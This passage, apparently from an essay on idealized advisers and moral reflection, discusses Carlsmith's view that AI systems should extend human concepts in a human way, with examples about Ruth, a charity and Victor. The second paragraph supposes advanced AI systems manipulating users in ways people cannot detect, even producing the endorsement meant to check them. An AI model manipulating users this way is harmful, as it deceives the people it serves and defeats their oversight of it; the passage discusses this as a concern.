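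In his later essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith asks for something less ambitious, which is that AI systems extend human concepts in a human way. (He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) AI systems will have to apply these concepts to situations that people have never considered, and there may be no objectively correct way to do this. For example, our existing moral practices may not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and different ways of extending those practices could give different answers. People may still care that a system uses the human method, because it is theirs.

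The system's concepts don't have to match ours exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI with "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman version of honesty, which it reflects on in a slightly inhuman way. It could still behave honestly in every case that matters in practice. Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable, and a system that is unsure can often ask people. He is more worried about manipulation. Advanced systems may soon be able to manipulate their users, including in ways that people can't understand, so they need to recognise and avoid forms of manipulation that nobody has yet described. If a system got this wrong, asking people afterwards whether they endorsed the result would be a poor check, since the manipulation might have produced their endorsement.

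Carlsmith's standard is faithfulness to how humans would reflect, which doesn't guarantee improvement. A system could extend the concepts of an eighteenth-century slave trader exactly as he would have on reflection, and so preserve his mistakes. Carlsmith recognises that people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value, and doesn't take a strong position on which humans a system should follow.

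### When an adviser's approval counts

We can find out what an adviser contributes by asking what he would have said if the person had started with different views. If another traveller had the same illness as Lonnie but craved beer, both men's improved selves would recommend clear fluids because of what they know about dehydration, rather than what each man wanted to drink. An adviser's approval is evidence of improvement when his knowledge, rather than the person's starting view, explains it and concerns something he could have got wrong.

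This is most plausible for moral questions where people's views depend on false beliefs about the world. Suppose Ruth and a neighbour who thinks foreign aid is useless both learn what a particular charity achieves, and both then want to give. Their agreement is some evidence for the new view, unless both relied on the same mistaken value. If all humans share a bias, their improved selves may share it too.

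In other cases, the adviser's approval defines improvement. If Ruth likes pistachio best after a careful tasting, that is all it takes for pistachio to be her favourite. Some constructivists think morality is like this, although their tests are more demanding. They can't also offer the adviser's approval as evidence that a view is better, since on their theory "better" means that the adviser would approve of it. What a doctor or a chatbot tells Ruth can still be evidence of what the adviser would approve, but she has to know which adviser the theory uses, and the five accounts describe different ones.

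Finally, an adviser with more information may still only repeat the person's starting beliefs. Suppose the neighbour learns that the charity saves lives and still doesn't want to give, because he thinks distant strangers don't matter. His improved self would advise him to keep his money and Ruth's would advise her to give, though both would describe the charity's work perfectly. Victor's improved self could likewise learn everything about the victims and still approve of the killings. That would show that Victor's mistake wasn't due to ignorance, but it would give us no reason to think he was right.
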